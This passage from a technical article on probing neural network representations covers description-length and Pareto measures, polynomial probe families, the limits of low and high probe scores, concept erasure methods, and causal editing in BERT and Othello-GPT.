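Since the best achievable loss is usually unknown, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the loss that the trained model actually reaches on test data:

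excess description length = online code − n × final test loss

This measure was developed to study fine-tuning, in which further training changes the model's own weights, but the formula could also be applied to probes. It can be calculated from an ordinary training run, and it depends on the training procedure as well as the data. It does not penalize missing information. If the labels are random and unrelated to Z, the test loss never improves, and the excess is about zero. The excess is also zero if the probe predicts every label perfectly from the start.

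### A different probe for each representation

Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the choice of probe and training method. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, choose the best probe for each representation separately. They score a type of probe P by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability it gives to all the labels together, averaged over a prior on its weights w:

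p(labels | Z, P) = ∫ p(labels | Z, w) p(w | P) dw

The evidence is low for a probe that is too simple, because none of its weight settings give the observed labels a high probability. It is also low for a probe that is too flexible, because the probe could fit many other labellings, so only a small share of its prior probability is on weights that fit the observed labels.

The negative logarithm of the evidence is also a description length. The evidence is the probability of all the labels, which equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Its negative logarithm is therefore the length of an online code with blocks of one label. The table of counts in the worked example is a Bayesian probe with a uniform prior. Its evidence gives 6.34 bits for A and 12.68 for B. The earlier code for A was 1.42 bits longer because the table did not update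 within a block.

For each representation, Immer and colleagues considered linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers, with varying penalties on large weights. On tasks about single words and pairs of words, the best probe was usually nonlinear. On two of the four sentence tasks it was linear, perhaps because the averaged word vectors were of little use there. Even linear probes could overfit if the penalty was too weak. Random vectors never scored higher than trained representations. They were drawn anew for each word occurrence, so they held no information, unlike the vectors of an untrained network.

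FastText scored higher than BERT for predicting tense and on every single-word task in Turkish. This makes sense as a ranking by ease of learning. Immer and colleagues point out that Turkish builds words from many small parts, and fastText builds its vectors from parts of words. It cannot be a ranking by information if BERT's vectors identify the word, because they would then hold at least as much information as fastText's.

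### Accuracy against complexity

A variational or Bayesian score depends on the prior. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours particular probes. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately.

One approach is to train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the representation's performance over a fixed range of complexity.

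For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and reflects the overall size of the weights. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels of all the training examples and measured how many of these examples a probe of the same design could memorize.

Restricting the comparison to the simplest probes gave the strange result that one-hot vectors outperformed BERT. A very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, which one-hot vectors encode directly. With the nuclear norm as the measure of complexity, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This is partly because the task is easy. A dictionary built from the training labels got 72% to 87% of words right in the five languages tested.

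Pimentel and colleagues therefore also tried parsing, in which the probe must find the word each word in a sentence depends on. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25, slightly below fastText's 0.27.

A Pareto plot shows the trade-off, but it still requires a measure of complexity, and some measures depend on arbitrary features of the representation, such as its scale. Doubling every coordinate of Z leaves the information unchanged but lets a linear probe make the same predictions with weights half as large. This halves the probe's nuclear norm, although the task is no simpler.

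### A ladder of polynomials

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* starts from this problem of arbitrary coordinates. Suppose two language models give identical scores to every possible next token on every input. Each model computes its scores by multiplying its last hidden vector by a matrix and adding constants. Under mild conditions, chiefly that neither model has unused dimensions in its last layer, the two models' vectors must be related by an affine map:

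Z′ = AZ + b

Here A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector. The map can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the vectors. The paper argues that, since the models behave identically, a probe family should not find a property in one and miss it in the other. If the family contains a function f(Z), it should also contain f(AZ + b) for every invertible A and every b.

The second requirement is that the probes be shallow, which the paper defines as forming a finite-dimensional linear space. Every probe is then a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. The paper proves that the only nonzero spaces of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree.

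The easy half of the proof is showing that these spaces meet the requirements. Substituting AZ + b into a polynomial of degree 2 gives another polynomial of degree at most 2. The sine function illustrates why other functions fail. A space that contains sin(z) must also contain sin(2z), sin(3z) and so on, because each is a change of scale, and no finite list of functions can generate them all.

This gives a series of probe families ordered by polynomial degree. The linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates, which is enough to compute the exclusive-or of Z₁ and Z₂, which equals Z₁ + Z₂ − 2Z₁Z₂.

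The theorem justifies excluding MLPs as probes only if one accepts its definition of "shallow". An MLP with a fixed number of hidden units also meets the first requirement, because its first layer can absorb A and b. It fails the second because the sum of two such networks generally needs more hidden units, so the networks do not form a linear space. The argument for affine maps is exact only at the last layer, and the paper suggests that vectors in middle layers may have different symmetries.

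The computation needed for a full quadratic probe grows quickly with the length of the vector. For a vector of 768 numbers, the probe has about 296,000 weights, and its training did not finish within the paper's computing budget. The rank-1 probe, which needs less computation, multiplies two linear scores together and adds a third.

The paper tested this probe on grammatical agreement in three small language models from the Pythia family. The probe had to tell whether a subject and a verb taken from different sentences matched in number (both singular or both plural). The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random matching pair above a random mismatched one, and chance is 50%.

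| Model | Linear | Rank-1 | Full quadratic | Products of raw coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 73.3 | 90.1 | 81.9 | 70.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 74.0 | 93.0 | 85.5 | 69.4 |
| Pythia-410m | 75.5 | 95.5 | 87.2 | 72.3 |

*AUROC in percent.*

The rank-1 probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The probes in the first three columns took as input 60 scores from linear probes already trained to detect features such as number and tense in each word, instead of reading the models' vectors directly. The gain therefore shows that agreement depends on a product of features that linear probes had found with the help of extra labels. The probe in the last column multiplied matching coordinates of the two words' raw vectors and did much worse.

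The full quadratic family contains every rank-1 probe, but it scored lower on new pairs because it overfit; it scored at least 99.5% on the training pairs. A higher degree also does not help when a property is already easy to read. In Pythia-70m, a linear probe for whether a word was singular or plural had a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 91.7% for a full quadratic probe.

The lowest degree that works can measure how hard a label is to read. Another experiment in the paper gave two Pythia models sentences stating whether A, B and C were true, then combined linear probe scores for the three statements. At every layer tested, "A and B" needed degree 1, the exclusive-or of A and B needed degree 2, and the parity of all three needed degree 3.

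This measure stays the same under affine changes to Z, but sufficiency stays the same under every invertible change. For example, replacing Z₂ with the exclusive-or of Z₁ and Z₂ is an invertible change that is not affine. It lowers the degree needed to read the exclusive-or from 2 to 1 but leaves the deficit at zero.

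## What a low score can and cannot show

A low probe score has four possible explanations. The information may be absent from Z, the probe family V may be too weak to read it, there may be too few labelled examples, or the training procedure may have missed a good probe that the examples would have supported. Only the first means that Z is insufficient.

Each explanation corresponds to one part of the gap between the trained probe's loss and the best loss achievable from the input:

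L − H(Y|X) = [H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X)] + [H_V(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z)] + [L_N − H_V(Y|Z)] + [L − L_N]

L is the trained probe's expected loss on new examples, and L_N is the same quantity for the probe in V that best fits the N training examples. The first two brackets, as before, are the information deficit and the information that no probe in V can extract. The third is the loss added by having only N examples, and the fourth is the change in loss from imperfect training. Only the fourth can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes gives a probe that does better on new examples than the best-fitting probe would.

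### Checking each explanation

Widening V tests whether the probe was too weak. A researcher can move from a linear probe to an MLP, then to a wider or deeper MLP, then to a different kind of predictor, such as a decision tree. If the loss on new examples falls, the earlier family was too weak. If it doesn't fall, an even wider family might still succeed, though wider families need more data.

If a probe's error is still falling as examples are added, it had too few, but a flat learning curve doesn't show that it had enough. In the parity task with 50 random bits, a probe that solves linear equations predicts no better than chance on most new examples until it has about 50 labeled examples, then gets nearly everything right.

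Poor training is rare for linear probes, whose log loss is convex and so has no poor local minima to get stuck in, but common for MLPs. Researchers can try several optimizers, learning rates and starting weights, and put all coordinates on a similar scale. They can also check whether a wide MLP can memorize a few hundred random labels. If it can't, and the vectors are distinct, the training procedure is probably at fault. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) describes two such problems with models of molecules. MLP training diverged on one model's 1,008-dimensional vectors until Steier compressed them to 128 dimensions. On another model's vectors, leaving out a linear probe's constant term lowered R² from 0.36 to about −28.

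### Planting a signal

A positive control tests the whole procedure. The researcher adds a known signal to the stored vectors and checks whether the same type of probe, trained in the same way on the same number of examples, can recover it.

For a linear signal, the researcher gives each example a random sign s, +1 or −1, and adds a × s to its vector along a randomly chosen direction. If the original vectors are roughly normally distributed along that direction with standard deviation σ, and a is 1.28σ, a simple threshold recovers the sign 90% of the time. A probe that gets only 60% right has missed a signal known to be there, so its failure on the real label is weak evidence that the representation lacks that information.

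A nonlinear probe needs a control task that is also nonlinear. The researcher can plant two independent signs along two directions, each with a shift of 1.64σ, and have the probe predict whether the signs match. A threshold recovers each sign 95% of the time. Comparing the two recovered signs gives the right answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 90.5% of the time if the errors are independent. Linear probes do no better on this task than on exclusive-or.

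Repeating the control with weaker signals shows the weakest signal the procedure can detect. The result applies only to signals of a similar form. For example, a probe that finds every planted sign would still miss the topic of an encrypted message.

### Absence without a probe

Researchers can sometimes show from how Z is made that it lacks information. For example, if Z is one of eight codes, it holds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about anything. Identifying one of 16 equally common classes takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so if the input determines the class, Z is missing at least 1 bit about it.

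When there are few codes, researchers can also estimate H(Y|Z) by counting how often each label occurs with each code. With 256 codes, two labels and 100,000 examples, the estimate is on average only about 0.002 bits too low. In this case, the table of frequencies is the best possible probe, so a wider family of probes could not do better.

Known noise also limits how much information a representation can carry. If a model adds independent normal noise to each coordinate, a coordinate with signal variance s and noise variance n carries at most ½ log₂(1 + s/n) bits. Eight coordinates whose signal variance is a quarter of their noise variance carry at most 1.3 bits in total, so at least 2.7 of the 4 bits in the 16-class example are missing.

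In an artificial task, researchers know all the probabilities and can calculate H(Y|Z) exactly, as in the example with a sign and five levels.

For many language models, mathematical results suggest that the last token's vector identifies the whole prompt. If it does, the deficit is zero for every label, and a low score must come from one of the other three causes.

### A feature in the middle of an axis

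A weak V can fail completely, as it did on a small network released as a puzzle in 2026. The network takes a frozen sentence embedding and predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or a country. Linear probes on the 64-unit second hidden layer read seven of the features with more than 97% accuracy. For the eighth, "country", which is true of about half the texts, a linear probe scored 43%, slightly worse than guessing, while an MLP on the same vectors scored 96%.

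The network stores country and food along nearly the same direction. Texts that mention food lie on one side of zero, and texts that don't lie on the other. Texts that mention a country lie near zero, and the rest lie further out on both sides. A linear probe can split this axis at only one point, so it cannot separate the texts near zero from those on both sides. Squaring the position along the axis is enough to separate them. By the next layer, the network has transformed the country feature so that a linear probe reads it with 96% accuracy.

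A researcher who had tried only linear probes could have seen from the network's own output that a low score didn't mean the information was missing. The network predicts all eight features with more than 95% accuracy, and everything it uses to do so passes through the second hidden layer, so the later layers are themselves a successful nonlinear probe. The same argument doesn't work for a single vector in a transformer, because later layers can also use the vectors of other tokens.

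### Intense storms

With real data, it is often harder to tell which explanation is right. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, tested whether frozen vision models retain the strength of tropical cyclones in infrared satellite images. They labelled each storm by the pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, with intense meaning below 980 hectopascals and moderate meaning anything else. They balanced the two groups and kept all images of each storm on the same side of the split.

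Linear probes did worse on intense storms with every vision model. To check whether the probes were too weak, Yao and colleagues trained an MLP and a small transformer on the features of DINOv3-base, the model with the best linear results. They also tried models trained on video.

| Features and probe | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-base, MLP | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| DINOv3-base, transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |
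| VideoMAE, linear | 0.333 | 0.434 |
| V-JEPA2, linear | 0.235 | 0.334 |
| X-CLIP, linear | 0.251 | 0.353 |

*Average error, in standard deviations of pressure. Always guessing the mean would give about 1.*

Nonlinear probes therefore also do worse on intense storms. But this could happen even if the vectors had lost no information, because strong storms look alike and their pressure is harder to measure. To rule this out, Yao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classification architecture, from scratch to predict pressure from the pixels. Its average error on intense storms was 0.4, lower than that of either nonlinear probe. They conclude that the images contain information about pressure that the frozen models represent poorly.

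The errors of the pixel model, ResNet-18, and the probes are not directly comparable, because ResNet-18's is in standard deviations of pressure on its evaluation set, while the probes' use the standard deviation for the whole dataset. If pressure varies less among intense storms, ResNet-18's lead is larger than it appears. Yao and colleagues give no figure for ResNet-18 on moderate storms, so we don't know its own drop and can't tell how much of the probes' drop comes from the difficulty of the task.

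The nonlinear probes may also be far from the best possible. On moderate storms, the MLP's error is 0.10 higher than the transformer's. If both receive the same vectors, that difference comes entirely from the MLP, and it is as large as the MLP's drop on intense storms. Learning curves and planted signals would help show how much of the remaining error is due to the probes.

Yao and colleagues also found that DINOv3's vectors for intense storms lie closer together and vary along about 60% fewer effective directions. Small differences in pressure are therefore harder to read from the vectors, but they may still be there. Shrinking every vector tenfold would also bring them closer together, and it would remove no information unless rounding erased the differences.

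They claim only that pressure cannot be read from DINOv3's vectors by one linear map that works across all storms, and they say that nonlinear probes or further training might still recover useful physical information. The results support the claim about linear maps, but leave open whether the vectors contain enough information to estimate the pressure of intense storms.

### Steering without decoding

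The steering in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which sometimes produced answers that no decoder could read, used function vectors. A function vector is the difference between a model's average internal vector on prompts with correct worked examples of a task and its average on prompts without any. Adding a multiple of it to the last token's vector can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples.

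The study tested 12 tasks, each phrased in eight ways, on six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 task-model pairings. For most tasks, a decoder counted as successful if the right token was among its top ten guesses at least 10% of the time. In ten pairings, steering worked but the model's own output layer, applied to the internal vectors, fell short of this threshold.

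The next step was to train an MLP with 1,024 hidden units on every second layer. It trained on 80% of a task's inputs and was scored on the rest, so it had not seen the test words in any phrasing. A second MLP, the control, trained on labels shuffled among the inputs. To pass the selectivity gate, the first MLP had to score at least 10% and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. Five of the ten pairings of task and model passed. The clearest pass was naming a word's first letter on an instruction-tuned Gemma model, where the output layer scored 8.1%, the MLP 91.2% and the control 34.6%.

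The paper concludes that decodable information was absent in some of the other five pairings. Three of these concern the colours of objects, where the control had made it impossible to detect a real signal. A fourth is finding synonyms on a Mistral model, where the MLP scored 4.9%. The paper's own results suggest that the MLP was unsuited to this kind of task, because it failed what was in effect a positive control. On the base Mistral model, the output layer read the past tense of verbs from the internal vectors with 100% accuracy, while the MLP scored zero at every layer tested. For capitals on the base Gemma model, the output layer scored 93.3% and the MLP scored zero.

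The MLP probably scored low on new words because it had to choose from the model's whole vocabulary after training on about 70 words. The past tense of a new verb had probably never been a correct answer during training, so the MLP had not been trained to give it a high probability. New synonyms pose the same problem. The results also show severe overfitting. Of the 591 probes that scored at least 95% on their training data, 426 scored below 10% on new words.

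The fifth pairing is naming first letters on the base Llama model. The test used 17 words in eight phrasings each, and the MLP got 45 of the 136 answers right (33.1%) while the control got 42 (30.9%). Getting one more word right in all eight phrasings would have added 5.9 points and taken the MLP past the gate. A success can also depend on a few test items. For capitals on an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the MLP's 11-point lead amounts to 16 answers, equivalent to two countries in all eight phrasings.

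The study also found some evidence that the added vector acts as an instruction. On the base Llama model, steering towards capitals worked best early, at around layer 6 of 32. Passing function vectors through the output layer produced few correct answers among the top 50 tokens, even for tasks on which steering was more than 90% accurate.

### Removing information with linear methods

When researchers try to remove information from a representation, they want a low probe score. Someone using biographies to predict professions, for example, may want vectors that reveal nothing about gender. Concept erasure replaces Z with a new vector Z′ that should hold no information about an attribute C but keep as much other information as possible.

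Showing complete erasure is the hardest use of the test. Complete erasure means that I(Z′;C) is zero, so no probe of any kind could do better than guessing, however many examples it had. A low score rules out only information that the probe's family could have found with the data and training used.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes how the main linear methods work. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the directions the classifier uses from every vector, and repeats this with a new classifier trained on what remains. Least-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE) uses a formula to find, in one step, a projection that removes the attribute's linear trace while changing the vectors as little as possible.

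LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than the best constant prediction. It makes the average vector the same for every value of the attribute, so a linear probe's average score is also the same for every value. Because log loss is convex in the score, the probe's average loss for each value is at least the loss at that average score. A probe that ignores the vector and always outputs the average score would therefore do at least as well.

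Vectors with different labels can have the same average and still differ in other ways. In the exclusive-or example, the average vector is (½, ½) for both labels, so LEACE would change nothing, even though the vector determines the label. LEACE would also remove almost nothing for "country" at the second layer of the puzzle network.

Training a network against a linear classifier has the same weakness. One person who solved the puzzle trained a new network to hide "country" from linear classifiers in two of its coordinates. On those coordinates, a linear probe's ranking score fell to 0.52 (chance is 0.5), but an MLP still scored 0.97.

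Linear erasure may leave all the information in place. Removing one direction from a vector of 4,096 numbers makes two inputs' vectors identical only if they differed solely along that direction. If no pair did, any two inputs that had different vectors before the erasure still have different vectors after it.

### Nonlinear erasure

Several methods are also designed to block nonlinear probes. One converts the vectors into a larger set of nonlinear features and applies linear erasure to those. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops probes that are linear in the new features, but a probe that combines the features nonlinearly can still succeed. Another method trains an eraser against a neural network that is trained to predict the attribute. The eraser may make that network fail but leave information that a new network can use. In experiments, Akbari and colleagues found that suitable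 classifiers could still partly recover the attribute after earlier nonlinear methods had been applied.

More recent methods try to make Z′ statistically independent of the attribute. If Z′ has the same distribution for every value of the attribute, no probe can learn anything about the attribute from it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the vectors to make these distributions match. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, minimizes the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between functions of the vector and functions of the attribute. With suitable sets of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent.

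HSIC still has to be estimated from a sample. Akbari and colleagues note that sufficiently complicated functions can show a relationship in a sample even when none exists, so the method favours smooth functions. As with a limited V, a relationship that only a very irregular function could reveal may then be too faint to detect.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines HSIC with a test of what information the vector keeps after erasure. An encoder turns Z into Z′, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct Z from Z′ and the attribute C. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and dependence between Z′ and C.

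If Z can be reconstructed perfectly from Z′ and C, and Z′ is independent of C, then Z′ provably keeps as much information about Z as any fully erased representation can. For vectors with discrete values, the argument is short. The encoder adds no randomness, so I(Z;Z′) equals H(Z′), and independence makes this equal to H(Z′|C). Once C is known, Z and Z′ determine each other, so H(Z′|C) equals H(Z|C). No other function of Z that is independent of C can keep more, because its entropy given C is at most H(Z|C).

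The theorem assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. Suppose instead that profession and gender are both balanced yes-or-no labels that match 90% of the time. A vector that determined profession would hold 0.53 bits of information about gender, so erasing gender completely would also remove some information about profession.

Simai and colleagues report a better trade-off than Obliviator between hiding gender and predicting profession on biographies represented by BERT. But they say that training on a finite sample may not satisfy the conditions of their theorem, so they rely on dependence tests on held-out data and on nonlinear probes, which have the limits described above. To make the probe test as strong as possible, a researcher should train new probes from several families after erasure, and check that the same probes succeed on the original vectors and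 on erased vectors with a planted signal.

### Atomic mass after linear removal

Steier's study of 2,000 small organic molecules shows how differently people can read a successful probe after erasure. Steier wanted to measure how much frozen models encode about a molecule's shape, as opposed to its composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions). Steier described each molecule's composition with six numbers, used linear regression to predict every coordinate of the frozen vector from them, and subtracted the prediction. Steier then ran probes on the remainder, called the residual.

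As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear probes on the residuals had an R² of about zero, while boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95 across six models. Steier considers the boosted-tree scores inflated, because the residual "should contain no relevant signal", and recommends using only linear probes after linear removal.

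A probe can predict mass on held-out molecules only if the residual holds information about mass. Steier explains that the regression removes only the linear part and leaves nonlinear functions of composition. The trees' scores therefore mislead only a reader who assumes that the regression removed all information about composition. Linear probes suit Steier's main question, which is what a linear probe can read, but they would be the wrong test of whether any information about composition remains.

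MLP results give further evidence that the residuals still contained information related to composition. Steier used MLPs on the residuals to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap, an energy difference between two electron levels. Composition alone explains 38.9% of the variance in this gap, so predictions unrelated to composition could explain at most 61.1%. The MLPs explained 83.3%, 78.9% and 75.3% for three of the models, so they must have used information related to composition, although Steier attributes their lead over linear probes to geometric information.

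The way the data were split limits what the trees' scores show. Of the 2,000 molecules, 1,931 share a chemical formula with at least one other, and there are at most 219 formulas. Steier used five-fold cross-validation and mentions no grouping by formula. If the folds weren't grouped, almost every test molecule would share its formula, and therefore its exact average mass, with a molecule in the training set. The trees could then have learned to identify formulas and output the masses seen in training. They would still need to get the formula from the residual, so this doesn't undermine the conclusion that the residual holds information about composition. But the scores don't show whether the trees would work on new formulas.

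The second detail is that Steier computed the residual for each test molecule by subtracting a term calculated from that molecule's own composition. The residual therefore depends on the composition directly as well as through the frozen vector, and the subtraction can add information. Suppose composition is a number c that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the vector has one coordinate that shows only whether c is above 2.

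| c | Vector | Linear prediction from c | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The vector holds 1 bit of information about c. The residual is uncorrelated with c, so a linear probe recovers nothing from it. But the residual has a different value in each row, so it holds both bits, and a decision tree could recover c from it perfectly. In the molecular study, too, some of the information the trees recovered may have come from the subtraction rather than the frozen model.

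Steier's account of the fitting is also inconsistent. In the introduction, Steier says the removal used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients and can leave some linear signal behind, but in the results section, he says it used ordinary least squares, which doesn't shrink them. Either way, leftover linear signal is unlikely to explain the trees' success, because the linear probes found almost none.

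LEACE could resolve the question about the subtraction because, once fitted, it computes the erased vector from the original vector alone and so cannot add information about a test molecule's composition. Steier applied LEACE to the same models, but did so to check linear probes' rankings. Training boosted trees on the LEACE vectors, with molecules that share a formula kept on the same side of the train-test split, would show whether information about composition survives in the frozen vectors themselves and whether the trees can use it on new formulas.

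## What a high score leaves open

A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If no test data leaked into the probe's training, a low test loss shows that Z holds at least a certain amount of information about the label, however powerful the probe is. This applies to the distribution the test examples came from and to the labels as the dataset defines them.

Researchers often conclude more from a high score than that the representation keeps the information. They may infer that the model uses the information, that the model rather than the probe computed the label, or that the probe detects the named property rather than something correlated with it. A probe can score highly even if all three claims are false, so each needs its own experiment.

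### Properties the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep a property that cannot help with their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained sentence encoders only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help an encoder choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample in which tense varied. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

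They then froze the encoders and trained MLP probes with 200 hidden units to predict each property on sentences where it did vary.

| Initial word vectors | Property during encoder training | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Varied | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Varied | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

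*Probe accuracy for one of the encoders, in percent. Chance is 50%.*

With pretrained word vectors, holding a property constant lowered a probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points in any of the four encoders. Much of the information came from those vectors, which already reflected tense and number before the encoders were trained. A high probe score may therefore show little about what an encoder learned from its own task.

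Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which an encoder had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" didn't affect the answer, but probes could detect it well above chance. Shortening the encoder's vectors made the "c" harder to detect without making the encoder worse at its task. Training pushes an encoder to keep what the task needs, but does little to remove other information unless the vectors are too short to hold it all.

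### Removing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the model's representation and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP, the iterative method described above, to remove the directions in BERT's last-layer vectors that linear classifiers used to predict the property. They then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words. Before the removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%, because its input included the word it had to predict.

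Deleting directions from a vector can do damage no matter what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
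| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

*Accuracies in percent. The third column is the score for always guessing the most common label.*

Linear probes identified where phrases began and ended with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six cases are too few to measure a correlation well.

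The result for phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's last step. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. Removing the information about phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries partway through and leave traces of them that its last step doesn't use.

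INLP also removes only what a linear classifier can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech (12 classes) from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probe scores on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently rebuilt much of the property from what remained. A model may therefore still use a property even if its output doesn't change after linear removal.

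Removal can also exaggerate how much a model depends on a property. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions for grammatical relations left only 30, with little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. LEACE is the one-step erasure method from the previous section.

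| Removed from BERT's vectors | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

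*Word prediction accuracy, in percent. It was 94.1% before any removal.*

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that BERT uses those two. The precise methods do give such evidence, because removing a few dozen random directions had almost no effect. But the drop for grammatical relations was only 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 for INLP. For the 12-class part of speech, most of the damage was to function words such as "the" and "and". Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the tests on phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

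### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Researchers can also change a property's value and check whether the output changes to match. *Emergent World Representations* did this with Othello-GPT, the board-game model from the first section. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour.

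The model had eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, and received no board, rules or information about colours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games cannot explain this, because a copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and so without a quarter of all possible games, had an error rate of 0.02%.

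The model seems to need the colour of the disc on each square to predict legal moves. Researchers trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the model's vectors.

| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| MLP | 25.4 | 1.7 |

*Lowest error across the eight layers, in percent. Always guessing "empty" gives an error of 47%.*

Training had made the board far easier for an MLP to decode, but this did not show whether the model used the board to choose its moves.

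The next step was to edit the vectors. Suppose the aim is to turn one white disc black. The MLP probe, now with fixed weights, gives a log loss for the edited board, and gradient descent changes the vector x to reduce that loss:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here α is the step size. Editing a single layer was unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier ones. The researchers therefore edited the vector for the latest move at each layer from the fourth onwards, letting the model compute the next layer between edits.

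They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. Over another 1,000 positions that legal play cannot produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had not seen such boards in training, but its predictions still followed the rules for them.

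The model's predicted moves changed when gradient descent altered the representation to change the probe's answer. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's accuracy is. If the alteration had affected only the probe, the predicted moves would have stayed the same.

### "Black" and "white", or "mine" and "yours"

*Emergent World Representations* concluded from the linear probes' poor results that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned this conclusion by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", as described earlier. On the new labels, linear probes did slightly better than the best MLP had on the original ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023)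 independently found that relabelling made linear probes work, even in a one-layer model. It points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, and that the model has to predict moves for both players.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the vector at each layer, instead of running gradient descent through an MLP. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the MLP method. Adding the "empty" direction made the model treat an occupied square as empty, with 0.02 errors.

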